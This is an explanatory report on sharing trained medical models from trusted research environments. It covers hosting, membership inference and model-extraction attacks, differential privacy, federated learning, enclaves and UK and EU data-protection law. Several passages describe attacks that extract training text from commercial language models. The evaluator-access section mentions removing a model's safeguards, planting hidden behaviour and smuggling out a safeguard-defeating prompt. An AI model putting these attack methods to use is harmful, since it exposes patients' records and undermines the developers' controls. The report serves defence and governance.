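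### Why hosting permits a more accurate model

Disclosure controls often make a model less accurate because they have to protect it against unlimited queries. DARE UK argues that a host that restricts queries can apply weaker controls to the model, so patients may get better predictions.

Hotchkiss and colleagues rate query-only access as low-risk and say that a hosted model doesn't need privacy-preserving techniques. That seems right for a model that gives a few known clinics coarse answers about their own patients, but it understates the risk of a service that returns detailed answers to many users.

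### Membership inference from answers alone

If the service returns precise confidence scores, a limit on queries barely hinders membership inference. The likelihood-ratio attack needs only one score from the real model for each person, because the attacker runs most of the computation on their own reference models. A limit of 100 queries a day would let them test 100 people a day.

Returning only labels, such as "high risk" or "low risk", makes the attack harder. The simplest attack on labels is the gap attack, in which the attacker guesses that someone was in the training data if the model gets their outcome right. This is weak against a good model, which is right about most people whether or not they were in it.

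A stronger attack measures how much a person's record must change before the model's answer changes. Suppose the model rates a 62-year-old smoker as high risk. The attacker lowers the age in the record, then the blood pressure, and so on, until the answer becomes "low risk". Models tend to be more confident about people they were trained on, so those people's records usually need larger changes. The attacker therefore recovers some of the information in the hidden confidence score, even though each query returns only one of two answers.

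*XposedMIA* (2026) reports the query counts for an earlier attack of this kind. That attack needed about 2,500 queries per person to match the best attack that used confidence scores, and about 12,500 in its combined form. With fewer than 100 queries, it improved on the gap attack by only about four percentage points. Below 300 queries, the attacker did better by adding random noise to the record and seeing how often the answer changed.

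Query limits work well here. At 100 queries a day, one account would need 25 days to test one person with the 2,500-query attack, and 125 days with the larger one. Almost every query would be a slight variation on the same patient's record, which should be easy to spot in the log.

Explanations can undo this protection. Some services report which factors most influenced a prediction, and *XposedMIA* describes an attack that uses such explanations to test, with a single query, whether a person was in the training data. The attacker needs some similar data to set the test's threshold, but doesn't have to train any shadow models. Doctors have good reasons to want explanations, so a host may not be able to leave them out. The host could instead give everyone the same general explanation of the model, though that would be less helpful for an unusual patient.

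Attackers are also limited by the queries and computing an attack needs. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) classes an attack as low-cost if it needs few queries per person and no extra models, and as moderate if it needs, say, one shadow model and 10 to 200 queries. It considers an attack largely unaffordable if it takes as much computing as training the original model. That last rule is reasonable for the largest models, but many TRE models are small. Anyone with a laptop and suitable data could train a hundred random forests on a few thousand patients each.

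#### Language models and lookup systems

Hiding the scores doesn't fully protect a language model either. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes a method by He and colleagues that uses only the generated text. It works because the similarity in meaning between that text and a real passage tends to rise and fall with the hidden probabilities. The paper itself looks for signs that a model was trained on anything about a given person, rather than on one particular passage. An attacker who could do this reliably would not need to have the patient's notes already.

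Some hosted language models look up stored documents before they answer. *BudgetLeak* (2025) tests whether a particular document is in that store by varying the maximum length of the answer. On a public collection of web passages, the attack reached an AUC of 0.974 with only two queries, so limiting the number of queries would hardly affect it. The host could instead fix the length of every answer. The attack targets the stored documents, not the training data, so a TRE that tests only the model would miss this risk.

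Where the loss of accuracy is tolerable, differentially private training protects more reliably than any of these limits. *DIME* (2026) tested membership inference on diffusion models under different query limits. When the models had been trained with DP-SGD, every attack fell to an AUC of 48 to 53%, close to guessing, at every privacy level tested. For a very sensitive dataset, a TRE should probably both train the model privately and host it.

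### Getting a hosted model to repeat its training text

Keeping the weights on a server doesn't stop a language model from reproducing text from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attacks that aimed to extract books from commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, through their ordinary paid interfaces. Once a first prompt had worked, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue the book. An attacker may therefore need little more than an account and repeated prompts. The attacks don't show that a patient's notes would be equally easy to extract, because famous books probably appear many times in the training data of such models.

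*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) expresses the theoretical number of attempts needed to extract a passage as 2^b, where b is a number of bits. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a passage at 10 bits would take about a thousand attempts and one at 20 bits about a million. Real attackers need more attempts than this. Longer passages generally take more attempts to extract, and extracting text from larger models tends to take fewer.

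A passage that is easy to extract isn't always a leak, since anyone could guess that "no known drug" comes before "allergies" in a clinical note. *Beyond Indistinguishability* therefore also measures how easily someone could guess the passage without the model, for instance by using another language model. The worrying passages are easy to extract but hard to guess. A limit of 1,000 queries per user may protect a passage at 20 bits but not one at 5.

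Limiting prompt length should also help, since longer prompts drew far more text from the model that Li and colleagues trained on Yale's clinical notes. A host inside the TRE still has the training notes, so it can also compare each answer with them and block any long match before the answer leaves. This would catch copied sentences but could miss a paraphrase or a single surname.

### Using the answers to build a copy

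In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to train a copy. *Caliber* (2026) describes an attacker with a standard subscription who sends many inputs, records the score that the service gives to each possible answer, and trains a new model to produce the same scores. The attacker doesn't need to know the original's structure. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), an attacker can save queries by choosing inputs that the copy is still uncertain about. It adds that copying takes fewer queries when the service returns detailed scores, but labels alone can be enough if the attacker can send more queries.

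Simple models need very few. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attacks that treat the answers as equations. A logistic regression with 20 coefficients and a constant calculates a probability p from a patient's details x₁ to x₂₀:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₀x₂₀

There are 21 unknown numbers, and each query gives the attacker one equation. If the service returns exact probabilities, the attacker can calculate all 21 numbers from 21 well-chosen queries. If the service rounds the probabilities to the nearest percentage point, the attacker gets only approximate values and needs more queries to improve them.

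More complex models are also vulnerable. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) recounts that in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues extracted decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries, and that in 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of commercial language models.

For a TRE, the main danger of extraction is that the attacker can query the copy without limits or logs, whereas companies mostly worry that competitors could take their work. Membership inference relies on the original model's slight overconfidence about a few people in its training data. A copy may miss this overconfidence even if it matches the original on ordinary patients, so attacks on the copy are probably less accurate than attacks on the original.

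An instance-based model is more worrying because its predictions depend on the stored records, so the records are among the unknowns in the attacker's equations. With 441 stored patients and 20 variables each, the records alone would contain 8,820 unknown values, and the equations would be much harder to solve than those of a regression. Giving strangers unlimited exact answers from such a model would still be unwise. The *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* restricts these models to trusted users even when a TRE hosts them.

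#### Can a host notice the copying?

Researchers disagree about how easily a host can detect extraction. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that weak signs of an attack can add up over many requests, even though each query may look innocent. *Caliber* is more pessimistic, because honest customers who use a service heavily can resemble attackers in the number and kinds of queries they send.

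A TRE is better placed than a company with a public API to notice an unusual number of queries. It can find out roughly how many patients each clinic sees, so 4,000 queries from a clinic that admits 40 people a day would stand out. It would be much harder to notice someone who added ten queries a day to the clinic's normal traffic.

Outside testers should also assume that attackers will adapt, because a defence that defeats only the most obvious use of one method may fail against a different method or a less obvious use of the same one. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) provides a useful design. It tests six extraction attacks under the same query limit and includes attackers who rewrite the protected answers before training on them.

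### Adding noise to the answers

The limits described so far make attacks slower or less accurate but guarantee nothing. Private prediction provides a guarantee by applying differential privacy, the mathematical limit on one person's influence, to each answer, so training doesn't have to change.

One method resembles PATE without its final student model. Several models, each trained on different patients, vote on every query. The host adds noise to the number of "yes" votes, then gives the user the majority answer based on the noisy count. Since each patient's data trains only one model, one patient can change at most one vote.

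This takes many models. At an epsilon of 0.01 per answer, the noise is typically about 100 votes. If 900 of 1,000 models vote "yes", the noisy answer is "yes" about 99% of the time. If only 550 do, it is "yes" about 70% of the time. Dividing 50,000 patients among 1,000 models also leaves only 50 patients for each, which may be too few to learn much from.

#### The privacy budget

Each answer reveals a little more, so the host has to keep a running total of epsilon, known as a privacy budget. The simplest method is addition. For 1,000 answers at an epsilon of 0.01 each, the total is 10. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total for k answers, if the host accepts a small probability δ that the limit fails:

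total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With δ at one in a million, the first part is about 1.66 and the second about 0.10, for a total of about 1.8. The total is lower because some answers make it look slightly more likely that a person was in the data and others make it look slightly less likely, so they partly cancel out.

An attacker who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient was in the data could raise that estimate to more than 99% under a limit of 10, but only to about 6% under a limit of 1.8. These figures leave aside the one-in-a-million failure.

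| Answers at an epsilon of 0.01 each | Total by addition | Total by advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 27 |

A popular service uses up its budget quickly. A hospital that sends 200 queries a day reaches 1,000 in five days. Twenty such hospitals would reach 10,000 in two and a half days, when the total is already 6.3. The host then has to close the service or give up the guarantee. It can resend an old answer to an identical query without using more of the budget, but it can't start a fresh budget every month, because new answers still come from the same patients' records and attackers can keep the old answers.

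Lowering the epsilon per answer doesn't solve the problem, because it adds too much noise. To give a million answers within a total epsilon of 1.8, the host would need an epsilon of about 0.0003 for each, and the noise would typically be about 3,000 votes. Private training avoids this because it uses its privacy budget once, and anyone can then query the model without limit. Private prediction makes more sense for a researcher who needs a few hundred answers than for a busy clinic.

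#### Users who share their answers

A limit for each user does not limit what several users can learn together. Suppose 100 people each receive 1,000 noisy answers. The total for each person's answers is 1.8, but if they pool all 100,000, it is 27, which is practically no limit. Ordinary query limits have the same weakness. Twenty-five accounts with 100 queries a day each can carry out the 2,500-query attack on one person in a day.

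One person could combine queries from many accounts, without accomplices, by opening all the accounts or stealing the passwords. Strict identity checks make this harder. The only complete solution is to limit the total number of queries from all users, across every service that uses the same patients' records. But then one heavy user can use up the limit and leave the other hospitals without a model.

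### Who pays for the service?

DARE UK says the researchers should pay to design, build and run the service, whether the TRE, their own institution or a third party hosts it. Besides the server, they may have to pay for outside testing, protection against people who flood the service with requests, and a contract that promises to keep it available. If the model is part of a certified medical device, the TRE may also have to keep the training data and software for about 15 years, at the researchers' expense.

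The price of providing query-only access depends heavily on the model. A regression can run on almost any server. A language model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and usually needs a graphics processor that is always available for clinics' queries. At £1 an hour, the processor would cost £8,760 a year, excluding maintenance staff. A hospital that relies on the predictions at night will also need on-call support, which could easily cost more than the hardware.

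Hosting saves some money. Hotchkiss and colleagues expect it to greatly reduce the work of evaluating models for release. The saving will be smaller if the TRE still tests each hosted model by attacking it through its interface, as it should when the data is sensitive.

A research grant may last three years, but a clinic may want to use the model for ten. A hosted model stops working when nobody pays for the server, while a released copy keeps working after the grant ends. Researchers should therefore usually release a model if it can pass the release checks with little loss of accuracy. If it can't, then before the clinic starts to rely on the model, they should agree on who will pay for the server once the grant ends. The obvious candidate is the health service that benefits from the predictions.

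## What can be done by running code where the model is kept?

With remote execution, users run their own code in the secure environment where the model is kept, and only permitted results leave it. They can measure the model's errors, retrain it on data from new patients or study its weights without holding a copy, whereas query-only access gives them only the model's answers.

Suppose a Scottish TRE holds a model that predicts sepsis, and a hospital in Leeds wants to know whether the model works on its patients. Through a query service, the hospital could send records and compare the predictions with what happened. If the model did badly on patients over 80, the hospital could not inspect the model to find out why, or retrain it.

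Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* (2024) lists three reasons researchers ask to export a model: to publish it so that others can check the work, to train it further on outside data, and to use it in clinics. The platform thinks none of these necessarily requires export. It would host clinical models as a service, but checking and retraining need some way to run code remotely.

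| Arrangement | Whom the model's owner has to trust | What leaves the owner's environment | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users send code to the model | The users, and the staff who check their results | Checked results | Using records that cannot be brought in |
| The model moves to a second secure environment | The staff and security of that environment | The model file | Getting the model back |
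| An encrypted model runs on a user's machine | The maker of the hardware and the authors of the software | An encrypted model file | Anything except making predictions |

### Sending code to the model

Hotchkiss and colleagues propose that TREs keep a library of trained models and treat each one like a dataset derived from patients' records. The TRE would store the model with its code, a list of the data used and a description of how the researchers prepared that data. Other researchers could then apply to test or fine-tune it inside the TRE. The TRE would have to decide in advance who approves these applications, since the data's owner and the team that built the model might disagree.

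A library would help with peer review. A reviewer could repeat the original tests, try the model on patients the first team left out, or attack it to see what it reveals. They could also fine-tune it, but the new version would still contain whatever the old one had learned about the patients in its training data, so it would also have to stay in the TRE. Some journals and funders require researchers to publish their models, and they may not accept access by application as publication.

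Users may not need to see the model or the records. A TRE could give them a dummy file with the same structure as the model but random weights, let them write and correct their code using it, and then run the finished code on the real model.

In April 2024, Dementias Platform UK was still looking for ways to let outsiders query models inside its TRE. By 2025, according to Hotchkiss and colleagues, it had developed model hosting and links to other environments for testing and fine-tuning models on outside data. They described early feedback as encouraging but gave no figures for models or users, so it is hard to tell how much researchers rely on the system.

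### Hiding records in the results

Researchers who can already see the records have little reason to hide them in a table of results. Ritchie and colleagues point out that people who send code without seeing the data have more to gain from doing so. Such a user could regress blood pressure on a single variable that equals 1 for one chosen patient and 0 for everyone else. The constant would be everyone else's average, and adding the coefficient to it would give the chosen patient's exact blood pressure.

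Ritchie and colleagues don't consider this much of a practical risk, because the trick has no genuine statistical use and anyone who reads the code would notice it. They are more worried about data hidden in a machine learning model's file, because the code that hides it may be hard to recognise. A TRE should therefore never treat a fine-tuned model as an ordinary job output.

Small results can carry hidden data too, but not much. A number rounded to three digits has 1,000 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits of information. A hundred such numbers can carry about 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, which is enough for a few patients' birth dates and diagnoses.

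The same arithmetic applies to stealing the model. Nobody could get eight billion weights out through a hundred rounded numbers, but a regression's 21 coefficients would fit easily, with about 47 bits for each. A limit on results therefore protects a large model much better than it protects a small model or an individual patient.

A TRE can reduce the risk further by letting users choose only from a fixed list of measures, such as accuracy by age group, and using its own software to calculate and round the results. This leaves less room for smuggling information out, but users can no longer investigate a problem that the list does not cover.

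### Moving the model to the data

In the sepsis example, the Leeds patients' records might be in a separate TRE. Thompson (2025) describes two ways to analyse data held in several TREs. One is to copy approved extracts into one place, and the other is to leave the records where they are and send a query to each TRE. The query may be a request for a count or may contain a partly trained model.

To send a finished model, the Scottish TRE would test it, agree terms with the Leeds TRE and transfer an encrypted copy. Leeds would check the file, run the model on its own records and release only checked results. The Scottish TRE would have to trust Leeds to protect the file, because it could no longer delete the copy itself. The University of Dundee's TRE assesses models both entering and leaving, since HIC explains that an incoming model may also contain data about individuals.

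Hotchkiss and colleagues rate transferring a model to another university or TRE server as medium risk. They would still require some privacy-preserving technique, and an agreement that forbids the recipient to attack the model or pass it on. The technique could reduce the model's performance. They trained differentially private versions of three models, and a support vector machine's F1 score (which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.92 to 0.60. A random forest's score fell only from 0.89 to 0.79, but its vulnerability to membership inference barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.74 on their scale.

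If Leeds has the same controls as the Scottish TRE, private training seems unnecessary, because the model would be about as safe there. An ordinary university server may offer much less protection, so a TRE should treat moving a model to one as a release.

Hotchkiss and colleagues' own scoring system could blur this distinction. In their example, researchers want to move a decision tree to their university's server. The tree was built from genetic, questionnaire and brain-scan data, with synthetic data used as protection, and it failed a membership inference test. The system adds up points for the data, the model, the destination, the protection and the failed test, and the total of 306 counts as medium risk. The score is only meant to inform a decision, but failing the test should probably stop the transfer whatever the total.

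If the model is fine-tuned in Leeds, the new version will have been trained on data from both sets of patients, so the Scottish TRE can't take it back without permission from Leeds, and neither can release it alone. The two should agree on what happens to the new version before fine-tuning starts.

Some TREs also refuse incoming models. In December 2025, UK LLC allowed researchers to apply to bring models in, though not to take them out. Its May 2026 policy forbids both. The December policy noted that a modern generative model can predict many more medical outcomes than a project has permission to study, which is a reason for caution even if the model file contains no personal data.

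Researchers can train a model from scratch in a TRE that accepts code but not models. This tests whether their method works on other patients, but it doesn't test the original model.

### Why federated learning does not settle the matter

Federated learning trains one model across several sites without pooling their records. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every site.
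2. Each site trains the model on its own patients and sends back the new weights.
3. The coordinator averages the weights, giving larger sites more influence.
4. The coordinator sends out the averaged model, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

If site k has nₖ of the N patients and returns weights wₖ, the average across K sites is:

w = (n₁/N)w₁ + (n₂/N)w₂ + … + (n_K/N)w_K

For example, if three sites have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they return 2, 1 and 4 for one of the weights, its new value is 1.9.

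The records stay where they are, but the updates can reveal them. In a logistic regression, one patient with characteristics x and outcome y changes the weights in proportion to (p − y)x and the constant in proportion to (p − y), where p is the model's prediction. Suppose a site trains on a single 62-year-old who developed sepsis (y = 1) and for whom the model predicted 0.4. The change is proportional to −37.2 for age and −0.6 for the constant. Dividing the first by the second gives the patient's age, 62, and the same method recovers every other characteristic. Larger groups and more rounds of local training combine the patients' contributions, which makes this much harder.

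Sites can hide their separate updates with secure multi-party computation, in which they split their inputs into random-looking shares and calculate only the combined result. Hotchkiss and colleagues warn that this takes expertise to set up, and that anyone who collects enough shares may be able to reconstruct the inputs.

Even if federated learning keeps training perfectly secret, the final model still resembles one trained on pooled records. It can memorise patients in the same way, and usually every site receives a copy. A kernel support vector machine would be a particularly poor choice, because the finished model includes actual records from the sites. Data providers in Hotchkiss and colleagues' workshop ranked federated learning last of six measures for giving them confidence in a model, and wanted other protection alongside it.

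Somebody therefore has to test the final model as carefully as any other, and the separation of the records makes this harder. No site can test the model on every site's patients, so each has to keep some of its own patients' records out of training and run the attacks locally. Averaging the results could hide a small hospital whose patients are easy to identify. It would be safer for the group to base its decision on the worst site's result, and to agree beforehand whether one site can veto a release.

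Agreements like this are a large part of the work. SAIL Databank, a TRE at Swansea University, led the SAFER project on analysis across several TREs. According to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*, the project produced governance models for doing this safely and legally, and guidance on how it affects TREs' operations.

### Running an encrypted model on a user's machine

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to stop whoever controls a computer from copying a decrypted model out of its memory, as they could with ordinary installed software. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with a TRE.)

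Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by an AI security company and an AI developer, sets out a design for running models this way. Applied to the hospital in Leeds, it would work roughly like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. The hospital downloads the encrypted weights and starts a program inside the enclave. The program itself contains no secrets.
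3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and the software that started it, and signs the fingerprint. This signed proof is called an attestation.
4. The enclave sends the attestation to the key service, along with a newly made public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If they match, it sends the model's key, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
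6. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model on the hospital's patients and returns the predictions.

If the hospital altered the program to save a copy of the weights, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key. But attestation proves only which program is running, and an approved program could still leak. The owner and the hospital therefore both need to read the source code. They also need to confirm that the program came from that code, which they can do by each building it separately and comparing the results.

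The hospital also gains some protection. It doesn't have to send patients' details to anyone's server, and it can check that the program doesn't send them to the model's owner.

The arrangement also lets the owner partly recall the model. If the key service stops issuing the key, the hospital can't restart the model. But an enclave that is already running still has the key, and anyone who kept the encrypted file could decrypt it later if a way to break the encryption is found.

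An enclave hides the weights but doesn't prevent attacks that use the model's answers. The program could limit queries, but some enclaves have no permanent storage, so restarting one might reset the count unless an outside server kept it. The hospital also can't fine-tune the model or examine its weights unless the approved program allows it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only making predictions.

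#### Weaknesses of protected hardware

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways an enclave can fail. In a side-channel attack, someone infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how the processor uses its short-term memory. In a cold boot attack, someone with physical access reads data that lingers in the memory chips after the power goes off. Physical attacks are a greater concern when the model is on a customer's premises than in a guarded data centre, because the person the model's owner distrusts may have unsupervised access to the machine.

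Large models are harder to protect because they usually run on a graphics processor that is separate from the main processor. Some graphics processors, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode. If the graphics processor has no such mode, the weights travel to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this method is not fully secure.

Mistakes around the hardware can be just as damaging. Anyone who can edit the key service's rules can give themselves the key. If the owner forgets to withdraw approval from an old program with a known flaw, an attacker can run it and exploit the flaw. An attacker may also be able to tamper with the tools used to build the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that one set of enclave tools was delivered over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them.

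The industry's stated aim for this technology is to make attacks during use uneconomic rather than impossible. That may be good enough for a model whose theft would cost a company money, but it seems inadequate for a model that stores patient records, because one successful attack would expose them permanently.

#### Speed and reliability at the bedside

A doctor treating suspected sepsis may need a prediction within seconds. Results from code run in a TRE may have to wait for a person to check them, so this approach suits research but not urgent care. A hosted model can return a prediction quickly, but only while the connection and the server are working.

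A local enclave avoids the delay of sending each patient's details elsewhere, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list shorter network delays among the possible benefits of placing encrypted models with providers near their users. But the enclave may need to contact the key service whenever it restarts. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until somebody needs it, so a hospital ward whose computer restarts overnight could be left without the model until the service is brought online. The hospital could keep a second enclave running as a backup, but staff would still need a way to assess patients without the model.

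### Outside researchers and companies' models

AI companies face a similar problem when outsiders want to examine models whose weights the companies keep secret. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) divide access for these evaluators into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. Grey-box evaluators see the model's answers and some internal information, such as the probability of each word it might produce, and may be allowed to fine-tune the model. Their white-box level includes the training data and the company's own test results as well as the weights.

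A model's answers alone can mislead an evaluator. A model that refuses a thousand dangerous requests may be unable to help, or it may be able to help but have learned to refuse. Fine-tuning a copy to stop refusing would help show which is true. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hurel and colleagues, also argue that evaluators without information about a model's design can misjudge what causes its behaviour.

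Deeper access makes some kinds of harm easier. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when evaluators can read the weights. When evaluators can change the weights, the main danger is that someone removes the model's safeguards or plants hidden behaviour. The researchers call these ratings indicative. Companies' concerns may have strongly influenced them, because they come partly from workshops that included AI companies' staff, and Google supported the project.

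The proposed controls would make an evaluation resemble work in a TRE. Evaluators would pass security screening and work in an environment that does not allow exports, and the company would log and review their sessions. An enclave could protect the weights while the evaluators' code ran on them. The company could also let evaluators change a temporary copy of the weights inside the environment and delete it afterwards, so that no change reached the public version.

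Capping the amount of data that leaves the secure environment should be practical for very large models, because evaluators' findings take up much less space than the weights. A company could set the cap at a level that allows a detailed report but would make copying the weights take years. The cap would not stop an evaluator from taking out a short secret, such as a password or a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards.

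Evaluators also have to trust the company. They need to know that the model they test is the one the company will release, and a fingerprint of the weights could help confirm this. Session logs create a conflict too, because a company that can see every test could train its next model to pass them. An independent host could keep the logs and show them to the company only after a suspected breach, but the host would need its own copy of the model, which would give thieves a second target.

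There is little agreement on how much access is enough. Hurel and colleagues note that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to internal components where appropriate. The code doesn't define the phrase, and companies' policies range from being fairly open to allowing almost no outside access to unreleased models. Companies and evaluators could make the promise easier to check by agreeing first on the tests and then on the least access each test needs.

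## What do data protection law and licences require?

Under UK and European data protection law, a trained model can itself be personal data. If it is, a hospital that receives a copy also receives information about the people in the training data and needs a legal ground for holding that information, as it would for their records. If the model is anonymous, data protection law doesn't apply, and only a contract or licence limits what the hospital may do with it. A licence can place useful duties on the hospital in either case, but it can't make a model anonymous.

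### The European test for an anonymous model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Regulators disagreed about whether a model's weights can count as such information. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data, because training turns text into numerical relationships between fragments of words. Two months later, the Irish regulator put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators.

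The answer, in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), was that regulators have to decide case by case. Weights can retain information about people even though they look nothing like the original records. A model designed to give out personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. For any other model, two things must be very unlikely:

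- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- that somebody could obtain such data through the model's answers, whether or not they meant to.

Both probabilities have to be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. The regulator must consider all the means the model's holder, or anybody else, is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on what other information people could get, how much time and money they would need, what technology exists and who can access the model.

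The anonymity test applies to every person, so an average attack score can't show that a model passes. A cancer model that protects 4,990 of its 5,000 patients and exposes the other ten is still personal data. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", but a data owner can't make a model anonymous by accepting more risk. The owner might reasonably give a hospital a model that leaks a little, but the hospital would then hold personal data.

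The kind of access matters too. The EDPB accepts that regulators may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anybody can download. It also points out that filtering a model's answers may not stop someone who has the model file from extracting data directly. A model that gives only anonymous answers through a query service could therefore still be personal data that the TRE can't publish.

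The organisation responsible for the model has to show that its privacy measures worked. The EDPB lists the evidence a regulator should look for, including the privacy measures used in training, the ratio of training data to weights, and who tested the model and how. Passing an attack test counts only as evidence of resistance to that attack. If the documents don't show that the measures worked, the regulator can find that the organisation broke its duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted data from the model. A TRE that keeps no record of its release checks therefore takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

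The opinion guides regulators and doesn't bind the courts. It also doesn't cover the GDPR's stricter rules on health data, so a hospital that receives a non-anonymous model would have to meet those too.

### Anonymous for one holder and not for another

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that whether information counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to Deloitte, a consultancy. The court held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone, even though it is for the agency that holds the key to the codes.

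A similar argument could apply to models. Suppose an attack on an addiction clinic's model works only for someone who has a list of the clinic's visitors. The model would be personal data for the clinic, but perhaps not for a university that could never get such a list. This argument would help a TRE that wanted to send the model to one known recipient, but not one that wanted to release it openly, because someone who downloaded it might have the list. The court wasn't considering trained models, though, so a TRE would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

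### When the training itself broke the law

Researchers might also train a model on records they had no right to use. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects anyone who later deploys it to check how its developers got the data, particularly if a regulator or court has found a breach. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and the original breach doesn't make its later use unlawful.

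This gives a hospital a practical reason to ask for a model's history before accepting it. It also means, oddly, that if researchers misuse records to train a model and then anonymise the model, others can lawfully use it. Regulators can still punish the researchers for the training.

### The UK position

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), doesn't have to follow the EDPB, but it has reached much the same view. The ICO has advised since 2020 that models can contain personal data, and it repeated this in *Tackling misconceptions* after some developers told it that their generative models don't "store" any. It added that generative models may hold their training data in a retrievable form, which may matter most for open-access models, but that the risk needs more research.

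The legal position is clearest for instance-based models, which contain training records. According to SCL's *AI and Data Protection*, a summary for technology lawyers of the ICO's guidance, storing or using such a model counts as processing any personal data in those records. Encrypting the file or adding a confidentiality clause doesn't change this.

The ICO has said less about models trained unlawfully. *Artificial intelligence*, a comparison of the two regulators by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that the ICO had not addressed whether the developer's breach makes a later user liable.

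In August 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance about anonymisation in research. According to Mondaq's *ICO Consults On Draft Guidance On Anonymisation And Pseudonymisation For Research* (2026), the draft says that neither working in a TRE nor generating synthetic records automatically makes data anonymous. Researchers still have to assess whether anyone could identify a person. By the same reasoning, a model isn't anonymous just because it was trained in a TRE or on synthetic records.

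The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI, which the courts will have to take into account. The code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026). For now, British TREs have general principles to follow but no official threshold for releasing a model.

#### Removing one person from a model

People have rights over their personal data, including in some cases a right to have it erased. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* says that these rights extend to any personal data in a model. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that ten large AI developers have changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data, but that the ICO accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model is still an unsolved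 problem.

If someone asks for their record to be erased, a TRE that hosts a model can retrain it without that record and replace the old version. If the TRE has sent copies to 30 hospitals, it has to ask each of them to install the new version and delete the old one. Data protection law allows exceptions for research where erasure would seriously damage the work, so a request might fail. But a model that has moved from research into routine care may not qualify for these exceptions.

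### What can leave under Europe's health data rules

The European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, will give researchers a common way to apply for health records across the EU. Permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms. Researchers will normally receive anonymised data, according to a summary by datos.gob.es, the Spanish government's open data portal. If they can justify needing pseudonymised records, they will be allowed to use them only for a limited time and in a secure environment, with no downloading or copying. Researchers may not use the data for marketing, or to set the terms of someone's loan or health insurance.

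Under Article 73 of the regulation, the public body that granted access must review each download from the secure environment and let through only non-personal data. The article makes no exception for trained models, so a model would have to count as anonymous, presumably by the EDPB's test. A model that failed couldn't be released even to a trustworthy hospital under a strict licence.

Most of the rules on research use apply from March 2029, and those for genomic data and a few other categories apply from March 2031. Until the rules take effect, national law and each environment's own policy apply. The European Commission is due to set technical requirements for the environments by March 2027, which might clarify how staff should check a model.

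The regulation could also limit how long a model can stay in the secure environment. A permit lasts at most ten years, with one possible extension of up to ten more, and the environment must delete the records within six months of the permit's expiry. A model that contains some of those records would presumably have to be deleted too, even if hospitals were still querying it. The access body can keep the formula for recreating the dataset, so a later project with a new permit could train a replacement.

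### The US ban on sharing genomic models

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, has a stricter rule for generative models trained on human genomic data that it shares with approved researchers. These researchers sign an agreement that forbids them to pass on the data or anything it classes as a "data derivative". NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) classes these models, including their weights, as data derivatives.

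Researchers may still train such models if NIH approves the use, but they may share the models only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and they may not keep them after the project closes. Someone who wants to keep using a model can apply to renew the project.

The rule applies regardless of how much a model leaks, so it bans a generative model trained with strict privacy protections just as it bans one that repeats its training sequences. This is crude, but there is a case for it while leakage tests remain unreliable, because people can't replace their genome once it leaks.

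The rule also has a gap. NIH wrote the notice about generative models and did not say how it would treat an instance-based classifier.

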